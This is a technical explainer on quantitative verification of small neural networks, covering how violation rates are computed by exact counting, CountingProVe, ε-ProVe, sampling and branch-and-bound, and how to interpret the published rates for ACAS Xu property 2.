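# Violation rates over the input region for small control and tabular neural networks

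## Violation rates and how they are computed

Formal verification of neural networks aims to prove that a trained network obeys a stated rule on every input in a given range, not just the inputs that somebody tested. Most verification tools return a yes or a no. A smaller group, the quantitative verifiers, instead return the *violation rate*, which is the share of the range on which the network breaks the rule.

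The violation rate is easiest to interpret for small networks whose inputs are named quantities. A collision-avoidance network may take five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. A credit classifier may take age, income and other columns of a table. An engineer can choose a sensible range for each input, and the resulting box of ranges describes situations that a pilot or a loan officer would recognise. The violation rate does not account for how often those situations occur.

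### A network, a property and a yes-or-no question

A neural network is a function from one list of numbers to another. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and applies a non-linear function to each sum. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Once training has set the weights, the same input always gives the same output.

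Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, use a network small enough to work by hand. (DNN stands for deep neural network, and # is the usual mark of a counting problem.) It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. With the weights that Marzari and colleagues print in the published version, the output is

y = −ReLU(5x₁ − x₂) + 3 · ReLU(3x₂ − x₁)

For the input (1, 0) the hidden sums are 5 and −1, ReLU turns them into 5 and 0, and the output is −5.

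A *property* is a rule for the network, made of a condition on the inputs and a required condition on the outputs. In the example, the input condition is that x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and the output condition is y ≥ 0. The *input region* is the set of inputs that satisfy the input condition, here the unit square. The property fails if any point in the input region breaks the output condition, as (1, 0) does. Verification tools usually search directly for such a point, here one with y < 0, and return SAT (satisfiable) if one exists and UNSAT if none does.

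UNSAT means that the network satisfies its property everywhere in the input region, while SAT means only that at least one violation exists. One network may violate its property in a sliver near one corner of the region and another may violate it over half the region, but the verifier returns SAT and a single counterexample for both. Someone choosing between the two networks, or deciding whether to retrain one of them, wants to know how much of the region violates the property.

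### The violation rate

The violation rate is a ratio of volumes:

violation rate = (volume of the inputs in the region that break the property) ÷ (volume of the region)

The *uniform distribution* gives equal probability to equal volumes of the input region, so the violation rate is also the probability that an input drawn from the uniform distribution breaks the property. Marzari and colleagues also use the violation rate to estimate the probability of an unsafe action. This assumes that the *operational input distribution*, meaning how often each input occurs when the system is in use, is uniform over the region. That is very unlikely for aircraft encounters or loan applicants, and nearly always false in general.

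The rate also depends on the bounds chosen for the input region. The example network violates its property on 40% of the unit square, as computed below. Restricting x₁ to the range 0.5 to 1 raises the same network's rate to 60%.

### Counting by splitting boxes

To find the rate exactly, Marzari and colleagues round the inputs to two decimals. Each input can then take 101 values, and the square becomes a grid of 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. Their algorithm takes a box and uses an ordinary verifier to check whether it contains a violating point and whether it contains a safe one. A box with no violating point adds nothing to the count of violating points, and a box with no safe point adds all its points. If a box contains both, the algorithm cuts it in half and treats each half the same way.

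For the example they report 8,951 violating points, a rate of 87.7%. A tree of three cuts gives exactly this total:

- Cut the square along x₁. The right half, from 0.50 to 1, has 51 × 101 = 5,151 points, all violating. The left half is mixed.
- Cut the left half along x₂. The upper part has 50 × 51 = 2,550 points, all violating. The lower part is mixed.
- Cut the lower part along x₁. One piece has 1,250 violating points and the other has 1,250 safe ones.

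The violating boxes add up to 5,151 + 2,550 + 1,250 = 8,951. The safe piece is the box from 0 to 0.24 in x₁ and from 0 to 0.49 in x₂. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) contains a very similar tree with the same box.

The 87.7% total correctly illustrates how the splitting adds up, but the violation rate of the printed network is 40%. Working through the two ReLUs shows that y < 0 exactly when x₂ < 0.8x₁, so the violating inputs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0.8) and area 0.4. On the same grid, the triangle contains 4,080 of the 10,201 points, or 40.0%. The point (0.5, 1) lies in the right half, which was supposed to be all violations, but the output there is +6. Swapping the two weights on x₂ does not give 87.7% either, since the rate then becomes almost 100%.

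The triangle also shows how the grid affects the result. With a step of 0.1, 48 of 121 points are violating, or 39.7%. With a step of 0.01 there are 4,080 out of 10,201, and with a step of 0.001 there are 400,800 out of 1,002,001. The count grows about a hundredfold at each refinement, so it is meaningful only for a given grid. The share of violating points approaches 40%, the area of the triangle. Accordingly, Marzari and colleagues treat the count as a stand-in for volume in their paper on safe regions.

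In a larger problem, a coarse grid can make the limits on the violation rate nearly useless. Marzari and colleagues ran their approximate counter at several resolutions on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose five-input networks are a standard benchmark. Rounding to one decimal gave limits about 65 percentage points apart. Three decimals brought them within 3 points and five decimals within 2.2, but five took about 30% longer to run than three.

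### Why exact counting does not scale

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether any violating input exists is NP-complete, which means, roughly, that it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting all the violating inputs is #P-complete, where #P is the class of counting versions of such problems. An efficient exact method for counting them would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in #P.

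The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations by "or". Small pieces of a ReLU network can compute this logic. Subtracting an input from 1 gives "not", and 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)) gives "or", since it equals 1 if at least one of the three q's is 1 and 0 otherwise. The n clause outputs add up to n exactly when all the clauses hold. If an output of n counts as a violation, the violating inputs correspond one-to-one with the satisfying assignments. Counting violations therefore means counting satisfying assignments, which is a known #P-complete problem.

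This is a worst-case result about networks built to encode logic puzzles. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) note in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* that it does not determine which problems are solvable in practice. That requires run times, which Marzari and colleagues measured on seven randomly generated networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and inputs ranging from 0 to 1. They ran both an exact counter with a 24-hour limit and CountingProVe, their approximate method.

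| Inputs | Networks | Exact counter | CountingProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 196, 210 and 234 minutes | 34 to 45 minutes |
| 5 | 3 | no answer in 24 hours | 121 to 124 minutes |
| 10 | 1 | no answer in 24 hours | 300 minutes |

The exact counter took over three hours on the two-input row because it calls a full verifier on every box in its tree. The problem itself is much easier than that runtime suggests. At the paper's resolution of 0.001, a two-input region has about a million grid points, and one could run the network on all of them. In their later paper, Marzari and colleagues evaluate a million random inputs in about 0.6 seconds, on networks larger than these. The problems in the lower rows are much harder to enumerate. Five inputs at the same resolution make about 10¹⁵ grid points, and at a million per 0.6 seconds, running the network on all of them would take around 19 years.

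*Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli, 2023) speeds up exact counting by replacing the separate verifier calls with quick estimates of the range of outputs that a box can produce, and by processing many boxes at once on a graphics card. The paper estimates that the old method would take about 28 hours for five inputs with twelve splits on each, assuming 5 × 2¹² boxes and five seconds per box. That estimate favours the old method, because halving every one of the five inputs twelve times would give 2⁶⁰ boxes if none dropped out early. Even with these speedups, exact counting of this kind is practical only because most boxes do drop out early.

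### Random sampling

The cheapest way to a number is to draw inputs at random from the region, run the network on each, and report the fraction that break the property. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent trials, gives the size of the error. If p is the true rate and p̂ the observed fraction among n samples, the probability that they differ by ε or more is at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). For this to be at most δ, the sample must have

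n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 99% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.01), this gives 5.298 ÷ 0.0002, or about 26,500 samples. This number doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has, and the computation takes well under a second for networks of this size. A million samples reduce the error to about 0.16 percentage points.

This is a *probabilistic guarantee*, a bound that holds except with a small, stated chance of error. It also works for any distribution one can sample from, so someone with recorded flights or loan applications can sample those instead of using the uniform distribution.

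Sampling can be easy even though counting is #P-complete because the hardness result concerns the exact count, while Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error by an absolute margin. An estimate of 0.3% plus or minus one percentage point does not separate a network with a few rare faults from one with none. Suppose that a network breaks its property on one millionth of the region. A sample of 26,500 inputs will then contain no violation about 97 times in 100. An empty sample of that size shows only that the rate is below about 0.017%, at 99% confidence, and the rate may or may not be zero. Marzari and colleagues make the same complaint in their paper on scaling, where they note that sampling methods are faster by orders of magnitude but can miss very small rates, which are the ones that matter in a safety-critical robot. Sampling also gives no boxes, because it finds individual bad inputs and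 proves nothing about the space between them.

### CountingProVe: randomised counting

CountingProVe uses random choices to shrink the problem until an exact counter can finish it. One run goes as follows.

1. Start with the whole input region and try the exact counter with a time limit of a fraction of a second.
2. If the counter runs out of time, draw random violating points from the current box (up to 1.5 million of them in the scaling test) and find their median along one input. The next round uses the next input.
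3. Cut the box at the median, which puts about half of the sampled violating points on each side.
4. Toss a fair coin, keep one side, discard the other, and go back to the exact counter.
5. When the counter finishes after s cuts, multiply its number of violating points by 2ˢ, divide by the number of points in the whole region, and divide again by 2^β, where β is a small tolerance that the user sets.

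Multiplying by 2ˢ undoes the halving. If each cut had split the violating points exactly in two, the last box would hold 1/2ˢ of them. Real cuts are uneven, but the method's guarantee still holds.

Each violating point survives s coin tosses with probability 2^(−s), and the estimate counts it 2ˢ times if it survives, so on average it counts once. Summed over all violating points, this makes the average of the estimate before the final division equal to the true rate, however uneven the cuts were. After that division, the average is the true rate times 2^(−β).

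Markov's inequality states that a nonnegative quantity reaches k times its average with probability at most 1/k. The true rate is 2^β times the estimate's average, so a single run overshoots the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). The experiments use β = 0.02, which makes this bound 98.6%, so a single run gives almost no assurance. CountingProVe therefore makes t independent runs and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if every run overshot. The probability of that is at most 2^(−βt). With t = 350 this is 2^(−7), under 0.8%, so the smallest result is a lower bound on the violation rate with better than 99% confidence.

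Running the same procedure on the safe points and subtracting the result from 1 gives an upper limit. Marzari and colleagues state the same 99% confidence for the two limits together. Strictly, the argument supports 98.4%, because the two chances of error add up. The difference hardly matters in practice.

A larger tolerance β shortens the computation but widens the gap between the lower and upper limits. On a two-input network with a true violation rate of 55.22%, β = 0.02 with 350 runs took 34 minutes and gave limits of 54.13% and 57.5%. Using β = 1.5 with five runs gives a similar guarantee and took 32 seconds, but the limits were 19.39% and 84.35%.

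In the published tests, CountingProVe offered little advantage over plain random sampling. All seven random networks have violation rates between roughly 9% and 95%, and 26,500 random inputs would have been enough to estimate each rate to within one percentage point in less than a second. CountingProVe took between half an hour and five hours to produce limits about 3 to 5 points apart. Its guarantee is more useful for small rates. When the cuts are well balanced, the lower limit is close to 2^(−β) times the true rate, so the gap between them shrinks in proportion to the rate. But balancing the cuts requires violating points, which come from random sampling. If the sampling finds none, the cuts are placed at random, and a single run that ends in a box without violations makes the lower limit zero.

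Even for a network with no violations, the factor 2^(−β) keeps the upper limit at 1.4% or more on average when β = 0.02. In the tests, the reported upper limits were between 2.3% and 2.9% on an ACAS Xu property that holds for every network.

### Sound bounds by branch and bound

*Sound bounds* are proven lower and upper limits on a probability. *Branch and bound* computes them by splitting the input region into smaller boxes until each box is provably all safe, provably all violating, or left undecided. It resembles exact counting, but it can stop at any time and still return valid bounds.

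The main tool is a quick calculation that bounds the output over a whole box. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, passes a lowest and a highest value through the network instead of a single number. In the example network, on the box with x₁ between 0.75 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.25, the sum 5x₁ − x₂ lies between 3.5 and 5. The sum 3x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 0, so its ReLU is 0. The output therefore lies between −5 and −3.5, and every input in the box violates the property. For x₁ between 0 and 0.25 and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.5, the same steps put the output between 0.5 and 4.5, so that box is safe.

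Cutting the whole square into equal boxes and applying interval arithmetic to each gives the following.

| Box side | Violating boxes | Safe boxes | Undecided boxes | Proven limits on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 18.8% to 62.5% |
| 1/8 | 18 | 32 | 14 | 28.1% to 50.0% |
| 1/16 | 87 | 141 | 28 | 34.0% to 44.9% |

The true rate of 40% lies inside each pair of limits, and the gap between the limits is the share of the square covered by undecided boxes, which are those the line x₂ = 0.8x₁ passes through. No finite number of axis-aligned boxes can follow a slanted line exactly, so some of the square stays undecided unless a grid ends the splitting. With two inputs, halving the side of the boxes doubles the number of undecided ones. With n inputs, it multiplies that number by about 2^(n−1), which is 16 for five inputs and 256 for nine. Proof takes so much computation because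 of this growth, which random sampling avoids.

Boetius and colleagues turn this into an algorithm, ProbabilityBounds, that spends its effort where it counts. It starts with a single box, the whole region, a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of 1. Then it repeats these steps:

1. Pick a batch of the boxes with the largest probability. Settling those would tighten the limits most.
2. Bound the network's output on every box in the batch. The authors use CROWN, a method that carries linear functions of the inputs through the network in place of plain intervals and so loses less precision in larger networks.
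3. Add the probability of each provably violating box to the lower limit, and subtract the probability of each provably safe box from the upper limit. Neither kind needs any further work.
4. Split the boxes that remain undecided and put the halves back in the pool. To choose which input to split, the algorithm tries each one with interval arithmetic and takes the split that promises the tightest bounds.

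The limits are sound if the output bounds are valid. In that case, the boxes counted as violating contain only violating inputs. The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added, and the total is a lower limit on the true probability of violation. The safe boxes give a lower limit on the probability of safety in the same way, and subtracting it from 1 gives the upper limit on the probability of violation. Both limits are valid after any number of rounds, so a user can stop at any time. On three ACAS Xu networks, an hour on a desktop computer without a graphics card brought the limits to within 0.7 percentage points of each other. The improved exact counter of Marzari and colleagues had needed between four and a half and twelve and a half hours on the same networks.

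Boetius and colleagues also prove that the limits converge to the true value if the algorithm runs long enough, provided that the splitting eventually reaches every input. Their fastest splitting rule does not meet that condition, but a variant that cuts the longest side of the box every few rounds does, at a similar speed. The limits are not completely certain, because they do not account for the rounding errors of computer arithmetic when box probabilities are added up, though Boetius and colleagues say that the method could be extended to do so.

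Like exact counting, and unlike random sampling or CountingProVe, sound bounds can prove that a rate is exactly zero, when every box is safe. They can also prove that a rate is above zero by any margin, with no confidence level. However, they are slow for networks with many inputs. Sampling reaches a known precision with a known number of samples, but nobody can predict how long the upper and lower bounds will take to converge.

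### Weighing the boxes by another distribution

A proof that a box is safe or violating does not depend on how likely the box is. Once a verifier has a list of settled boxes, the same list therefore gives sound bounds on the probability of violation under any distribution for which one can compute the probability of a box. The lower bound is the total probability of the violating boxes, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the safe ones. The uniform distribution, where the probability of a box is its share of the volume, is the simplest case.

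In the example, suppose that large values of x₁ are more common than small ones, with a probability density of 2x₁ on the range from 0 to 1, while x₂ stays uniform and independent of x₁. The 256 boxes of side 1/16 can be reused without any new computation on the network. Under the uniform distribution, they bound the probability of violation between 34.0% and 44.9%. Under the skewed distribution, they bound it between 47.0% and 58.1%, a range that does not overlap the first, and the true value is 53.3%.

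Boxes refined for one distribution may fit another poorly. ProbabilityBounds refines the boxes that are likely under its original distribution, so if a new distribution puts most of its weight where the boxes are still coarse, the limits will be sound but wide. Splitting the boxes further with the new weights can tighten the limits.

The requirement that box probabilities be computable is fairly mild. Boetius and colleagues list discrete distributions, single continuous variables with a known cumulative distribution function, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from a chain of conditional ones. Correlated Gaussian inputs do not qualify directly, but adding a linear layer in front of the network allows its inputs to be independent Gaussians instead.

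The requirement limits how a verifier may split. The fastest yes-or-no verifiers split on the state of hidden units, handling separately the inputs for which a given ReLU is on and those for which it is off. The resulting pieces have slanted sides, and Boetius and colleagues avoid them because their probabilities take a lot of computation. The later *BaB-prob* (2025) does split on hidden units. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues use random samples to locate the border between safe and unsafe inputs, grow a regression tree on those samples to decide where to cut, and then refine the most probable pieces to get a guaranteed range. The guarantee does not depend on the samples, which only suggest where to cut.

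## ACAS Xu: how much of the input region breaks property 2

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks one other aircraft, the intruder, and advises its own aircraft to turn or carry on. Researchers have compared verifiers on an early neural-network prototype since 2017. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), still lists it among the annual contest's benchmarks. A tool earns ten points for a proof or a valid counterexample, so the scores don't reflect how many counterexamples there are.

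### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu model encounters as a partially observable Markov decision process, which describes a series of decisions made with imperfect information. Solving the model gives a lookup table from sensor measurements to the advisories that best balance the risk of collision against the number of unnecessary alerts. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the table takes up over 2GB, and mention concern about whether certified avionics hardware has enough memory for it. Engineers explored replacing the table with a neural network that approximates it, because a network only has to store its weights.

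They began with a single network and later replaced it with an array of 45 to make each lookup faster. The table has seven inputs. Two of them select the network, which takes the other five as its inputs. The first selecting input is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The second is τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, rounded to 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 seconds. Network 2-7, for example, is for a previous advisory of "weak left" (the second value) and a τ of 60 seconds (the seventh).

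Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and a total of 13,305 weights and biases. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks take up about 2.4MB, consistent with the "less than 3MB" that Katz and colleagues report.

| Input | Meaning | Full range | Range in property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder, in feet | 0 to 60,760 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 |
| θ | bearing of the intruder from the own aircraft's heading, in radians | −π to π | −π to π |
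| ψ | heading of the intruder relative to the own aircraft's heading, in radians | −π to π | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the own aircraft, in feet per second | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder, in feet per second | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 |

Katz and colleagues give property 2 one-sided limits, such as ρ ≥ 55,947.691, so the other ends of the ranges come from their property 7, which covers the whole input domain. The largest distance, 60,760 feet, is ten nautical miles. Angles increase counterclockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left.

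The five outputs are scores for the *advisories*: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3.

### What counts as a violation of property 2

ACAS Xu chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Property 2 applies to the 36 networks used when the previous advisory was a turn. It requires that when the intruder is distant and much slower than the own aircraft, clear of conflict does not have the highest of the five scores, which would make it the worst option.

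The sign convention is easy to get wrong because most classifiers choose the class with the highest output. Under that convention, property 2 would bar the system from reporting clear of conflict when the intruder is far away and slow, which is the opposite of what the property means.

At a violating input, clear of conflict has the highest (worst) score, so the network recommends one of the four turns even though the intruder is more than nine nautical miles away. A violation is therefore a needless alert and never a missed one, because the network misses an alert only when clear of conflict has the lowest score.

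The violation rate also undercounts needless alerts, because a network that ranks clear of conflict second, third or fourth recommends a turn but still satisfies property 2. A network could therefore recommend a turn at every point in the region and have a violation rate of zero.

Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks but judged them acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. A network that has just recommended a turn may therefore recommend one again even when the intruder is far away. This explains why clear of conflict isn't ranked first, but it is less clear why it should be ranked last, below a strong turn in the opposite direction to the previous one.

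### Properties about an intruder close ahead

Properties 3 and 4 concern missed alerts. Both require that clear of conflict not have the lowest score when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost directly ahead. Katz and colleagues checked both properties on 42 networks, leaving out the three with a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of 60 seconds or more. Both properties held on all 42, so their violation rates on those networks are zero.

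In property 3, the two aircraft fly towards each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second, so they pass each other in less than a second. A strong turn started immediately would move the own aircraft sideways by at most about 22 feet. The property is a sensible check that the network raises an alert, but the alert would come too late to help.

In property 4, the intruder flies in the same direction at a lower speed, and the gap closes at 200 to 500 feet per second. That leaves three to nine seconds before it closes, so a missed alert would matter more. Property 4 also fixes the relative heading ψ at exactly 0, so its input region has no volume in five dimensions, and a violation rate can only be defined over the other four inputs.

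### ε-ProVe: sampling inside boxes

Several of the published rates for property 2 come from ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in their paper on safe regions. Like branch and bound, it cuts the input region into boxes and sorts them into safe and violating ones, but it tests each box with random samples instead of a proof.

The method first reduces the property to the sign of a single number by adding a layer to the network. For property 2, a suitable number is the highest of the four turn scores minus the score for clear of conflict. It is positive when some turn scores worse than clear of conflict, which means that the input is safe, and negative when the input is a violation. The algorithm then repeats these steps, starting from the whole region:

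1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from a box, run the network on them, and record the lowest and highest results.
2. If the lowest result is zero or more, label the box safe. If the highest is negative, label it violating.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and put both parts back in the queue.
4. Stop cutting after 18 splits, and leave any mixed boxes that remain undecided.

The reported safe rate is the share of the input region covered by boxes labelled safe. Undecided boxes don't count towards it, so it tends to be too low, and subtracting it from 100% tends to overstate the violation rate.

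The choice of 3,500 samples comes from a result the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Suppose more than 0.5% of a box violates the property. Each random input is then safe with probability below 0.995, and the probability that all 3,500 are safe is below 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. Even if the algorithm labels 10,000 boxes, the chance that at least one of them is wrong in this way is below 0.024%. This is within the 0.1% allowed by the 99.9% confidence that Marzari and colleagues aim for.

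The guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each "safe" box to violate the property, so the upper limit on the violation rate should strictly be about half a percentage point higher than 100% minus the safe rate. In a test on a small two-input network, an exact counter found violations in only 2 of 252 boxes, covering 0.031% of one and 0.049% of the other. In practice, the labels seem to be much more accurate than the guarantee requires.

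This matters most when ε-ProVe reports that a whole region is safe. For network 3-3, it labelled the entire region safe after a single draw of 3,500 inputs, which took 0.4 seconds. A network with a violation rate of 0.01% would pass the same test about 70% of the time. Marzari and colleagues used VeriNet, a conventional yes-or-no verifier, to prove that the property holds for 3-3.

The rule for placing cuts strongly affects the running time. The best rule places each cut at the input and position that most cleanly separate the safe samples from the violating ones. On network 2-1, it produced 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. Cutting along a randomly chosen input produced between 22,000 and 32,000 boxes and took over four minutes.

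### The published rates

The table shows eight networks for which Marzari and colleagues published rates, and 5-3, which is missing from their results. The sampled rates come from one million random inputs per network. CountingProVe is the randomised counter whose limits hold with about 99% confidence. The last column is 100% minus the safe rate from ε-ProVe, without the extra half point.

| Network | Previous advisory | τ | Sampled rate | CountingProVe | ε-ProVe, upper limit |
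|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2 | weak left | 1 s | 1.34% | 1.06% to 4.81% | 2.88% |
| 2-7 | weak left | 60 s | 2.65% | 2.35% to 5.22% | 4.31% |
| 2-9 | weak left | 100 s | 0.30% | 0.18% to 2.77% | 0.76% |
| 3-1 | weak right | 0 s | 1.85% | 1.62% to 4.98% | 2.63% |
| 3-6 | weak right | 40 s | 1.83% | 1.71% to 4.48% | 3.66% |
| 3-7 | weak right | 60 s | 0.18% | 0.14% to 2.64% | 1.84% |
| 4-1 | strong left | 0 s | 0.40% | 0.33% to 3.04% | 1.09% |
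| 4-7 | strong left | 60 s | 1.83% | 1.67% to 4.33% | 3.66% |
| 5-3 | strong right | 5 s | not listed | not listed | not listed |

Two rows probably contain misprints. For 3-7, the printed safe rate of 98.16% doesn't match the 0.66% gap between ε-ProVe and sampling in the same row. A safe rate of 99.16% would match, and the upper limit would then be 0.84%. The safe rates for 4-7 are identical to those for 3-6 in both columns, which looks like a copying error, though CountingProVe's separate limits for 4-7 are compatible with a rate of 1.83%.

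Across the 32 networks with violations that both papers cover, the sampled rates range from 0.15% (network 4-9) to 2.80% (network 5-7) and average about 1.5%. All lie within CountingProVe's bounds.

CountingProVe took about four hours per network on a PC with a graphics card, ε-ProVe took 4 to 28 seconds on an Apple M2 computer, and a million random samples took about half a second. CountingProVe is slow partly because each of its 350 runs starts with 45 cuts, and it looks for up to three million violating points to place each cut. One cut can therefore use more samples than the whole random-sampling estimate.

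ProVe_SLR, the faster exact counter from Marzari et al.'s work on scaling, and Boetius et al.'s ProbabilityBounds algorithm give firmer results but need an hour or more per network. Boetius et al. did not run ProVe_SLR because it takes so much computation, and instead compared their times with the published ones. Their desktop computer was less powerful than the machine used for the published times, so the comparison is unlikely to favor ProbabilityBounds. After an hour, the bounds from ProbabilityBounds are still 0.7 percentage points apart. That gap is small next to network 2-7's violation rate of 2.65%, but more than twice the rate of 2-9 or 3-7.

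Random sampling is good enough for all the rates in the table, since even at 0.15%, a million samples contain about 1,500 violations. Sound bounds would add more for networks with few or no violations. For network 3-2, CountingProVe's lower limit is zero, and the network is not in the ε-ProVe results. Katz and colleagues found that property 2 held on only one of the 36 networks, but Marzari and colleagues later proved it on two, 3-3 and 4-2, with the verifier α,β-CROWN. One of the 35 violations reported in 2017 must therefore be wrong. Network 5-3 probably does violate the property, but it is missing from both the CountingProVe and ε-ProVe results, and these papers give no rate for it.

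The rates are also easier to interpret than raw counts. Marzari and colleagues write that with three decimals per input, their lower limit for network 2-7 amounts to at least 23,547 violating points. That is 2.35% of the 1,001 × 1,001 points in a two-input grid, but ACAS Xu networks have five inputs. At the same rate, a five-input grid would contain about 24 trillion violating points.

### A very fast aircraft and a very slow one

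In property 2, the own aircraft flies at 1,145 to 1,200 feet per second, or 678 to 711 knots. The speed of sound is about 661 knots at sea level in air at 15 °C, and about 574 knots at 36,000 feet, where the air is colder. The own aircraft is therefore supersonic, at least about Mach 1.03 at sea level and Mach 1.18 at 36,000 feet, which is unusual for any aircraft and especially for an unmanned one.

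The intruder flies at 60 feet per second (about 36 knots) or less, which is too slow for most aeroplanes to stay in the air. It could be a balloon, a small drone, or a helicopter hovering or moving slowly.

The bearing θ can take any value, so in half of the region the intruder is also behind the own aircraft. An intruder at 36 knots cannot catch a supersonic aircraft, so any turn in that half is needless.

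The region is a tiny part of the input domain. It covers 7.9% of the range of distances, 5% of the range of own speeds and 5% of the range of intruder speeds, and it includes all bearings and headings:

0.0792 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0002

The property 2 region makes up about one part in 5,000 of the whole input domain. Violations on network 2-7 cover 2.65% of the region, or about 5 millionths of the domain. This figure excludes any needless alerts outside the region, which property 2 doesn't address.

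The region of property 3 is about one part in 40 million, which is about 8,000 times smaller than the region of property 2. But a missed alert is more serious than a needless one, so the size of a region does not indicate how serious its violations are.

### The rate depends on the coordinates

Violation rates are based on volumes, so they depend on which quantities describe the encounter. Switching from distance and bearing to a position on the map changes the rates, but switching from feet to metres doesn't, because it stretches every part of the range equally.

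If distance and bearing are uniform, an intruder is as likely to be within one nautical mile as between nine and ten. But the outer ring has 19 times the area of the inner disc, so an intruder whose position is uniform over the ground is 19 times as likely to be in the ring.

The *density ratio* is how many times more likely an input is under one distribution than under the uniform one. When the position is uniform over the ground, the density ratio at distance ρ is ρ divided by the average distance in the region.

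In property 2, distances range from 55,948 to 60,760 feet and average 58,354 feet, so the density ratio is between 0.959 and 1.041. The violation rate can therefore change by at most about 4% of its value. For network 2-7, the rate would be between 2.54% and 2.76% instead of 2.65%.

Over the whole domain, the density ratio ranges from 0 to 2, and switching from uniform distance to uniform position over the ground has a much larger effect. The probability of being within the nearest nautical mile falls from 10% to 1%, and the probability of the distances in property 3 falls from 0.49% to 0.027%, an 18-fold drop.

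The intruder's velocity causes a similar problem, which affects property 2 directly. The heading ψ and speed v_int are the direction and length of a velocity vector, just as bearing and distance describe a position. If all velocity vectors up to 60 feet per second are equally likely, slow speeds become rarer and the density ratio is v_int ÷ 30, which rises from 0 for a stationary intruder to 2 at 60 feet per second.

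This could raise the rate for 2-7 from 2.65% to 5.2% if all the violations were at the highest intruder speeds, or lower it to 0.07% if they were all at the lowest. One could measure the actual effect by weighting the random samples.

The region's share of the domain also depends on which coordinates are assumed uniform. It is 1 in 5,000 for the original coordinates, 1 in 2,600 if positions are uniform over the ground, and 1 in 53,000 if the intruder's velocity vectors are uniform too. None of these is the correct share, because real traffic isn't uniform in any of these coordinates.

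### Is it the probability of an unsafe action?

For ACAS Xu and property 2, the violation rate doesn't estimate how likely an unsafe action is in normal operation, although Marzari and colleagues present it that way.

The action is a needless turn, which isn't unsafe in the way a missed alert is, and Katz and colleagues considered it acceptable. It still has drawbacks and could lead to another conflict in crowded airspace, but property 2 doesn't cover these effects.

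The rate is also conditional on being in the region. The probability of a violation in use is a product:

P(violation) = P(input is in the region) × P(violation, given that the input is in the region)

The violation rate is at best an estimate of the second factor. The first is likely to be extremely small, because it requires a supersonic unmanned aircraft to be more than nine nautical miles from something that is barely moving. The previous advisory must also have been a turn, because property 2 covers only the 36 networks used in that case, and an aircraft that has had no reason to turn uses one of the other nine.

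Using the rate to estimate even the second factor assumes that operational inputs are uniformly distributed over the region. If nothing is known about their distribution, a violation rate of 2.65% is compatible with any value of that factor from 0 to 100%, because all the traffic in the region could lie outside the violating part or inside it.

If no input in the region is more than k times as likely as under the uniform distribution, the probability of a violation there is at most k times the violation rate. With k = 3, the limit for network 2-7 would be about 8%. Finding k requires data or a model of the traffic.

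Combining the 36 per-network rates into a rate for the whole system would require knowing how often each previous advisory and each value of τ occurs. The 1.5% average weights the networks it includes equally.

### What the rate can support

The rate is still useful for comparisons, and Marzari and colleagues list model selection first among its uses. The 45 ACAS Xu networks aren't alternatives to each other, because each is for a different situation. But the rate can show which network to retrain first, and how two trained versions of the same network compare on the same region.

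Comparing the networks needs a precise method. All 34 of CountingProVe's published intervals for property 2 contain the range from 2.35% to 2.50%, so they cannot rank any two of the networks, even after four hours of computation for each. The safe rates from ε-ProVe can give the wrong order, because the number of undecided boxes varies between networks. They put upper limits on the violation rate of 4.28% for network 2-5 and 3.85% for 5-7, but the sampled rates are 1.81% and 2.80%. Sampling separates the two easily, because the error from a million samples is a few hundredths of a percentage point at these rates.

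The sampled rates also give some evidence about where the violations come from. The region of property 2 includes all bearings and headings, so mirroring an encounter, which swaps left and right, keeps it in the region. If the lookup table treats left and right alike, as one would expect, networks that copy it well should have the same violation rate for previous left and right turns of the same strength at the same τ.

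They often don't:

| τ | Previous left turn | Previous right turn |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s, weak turns | 2.65% (2-7) | 0.18% (3-7) |
| 100 s, weak turns | 0.30% (2-9) | 2.66% (3-9) |
| 100 s, strong turns | 0.15% (4-9) | 2.17% (5-9) |

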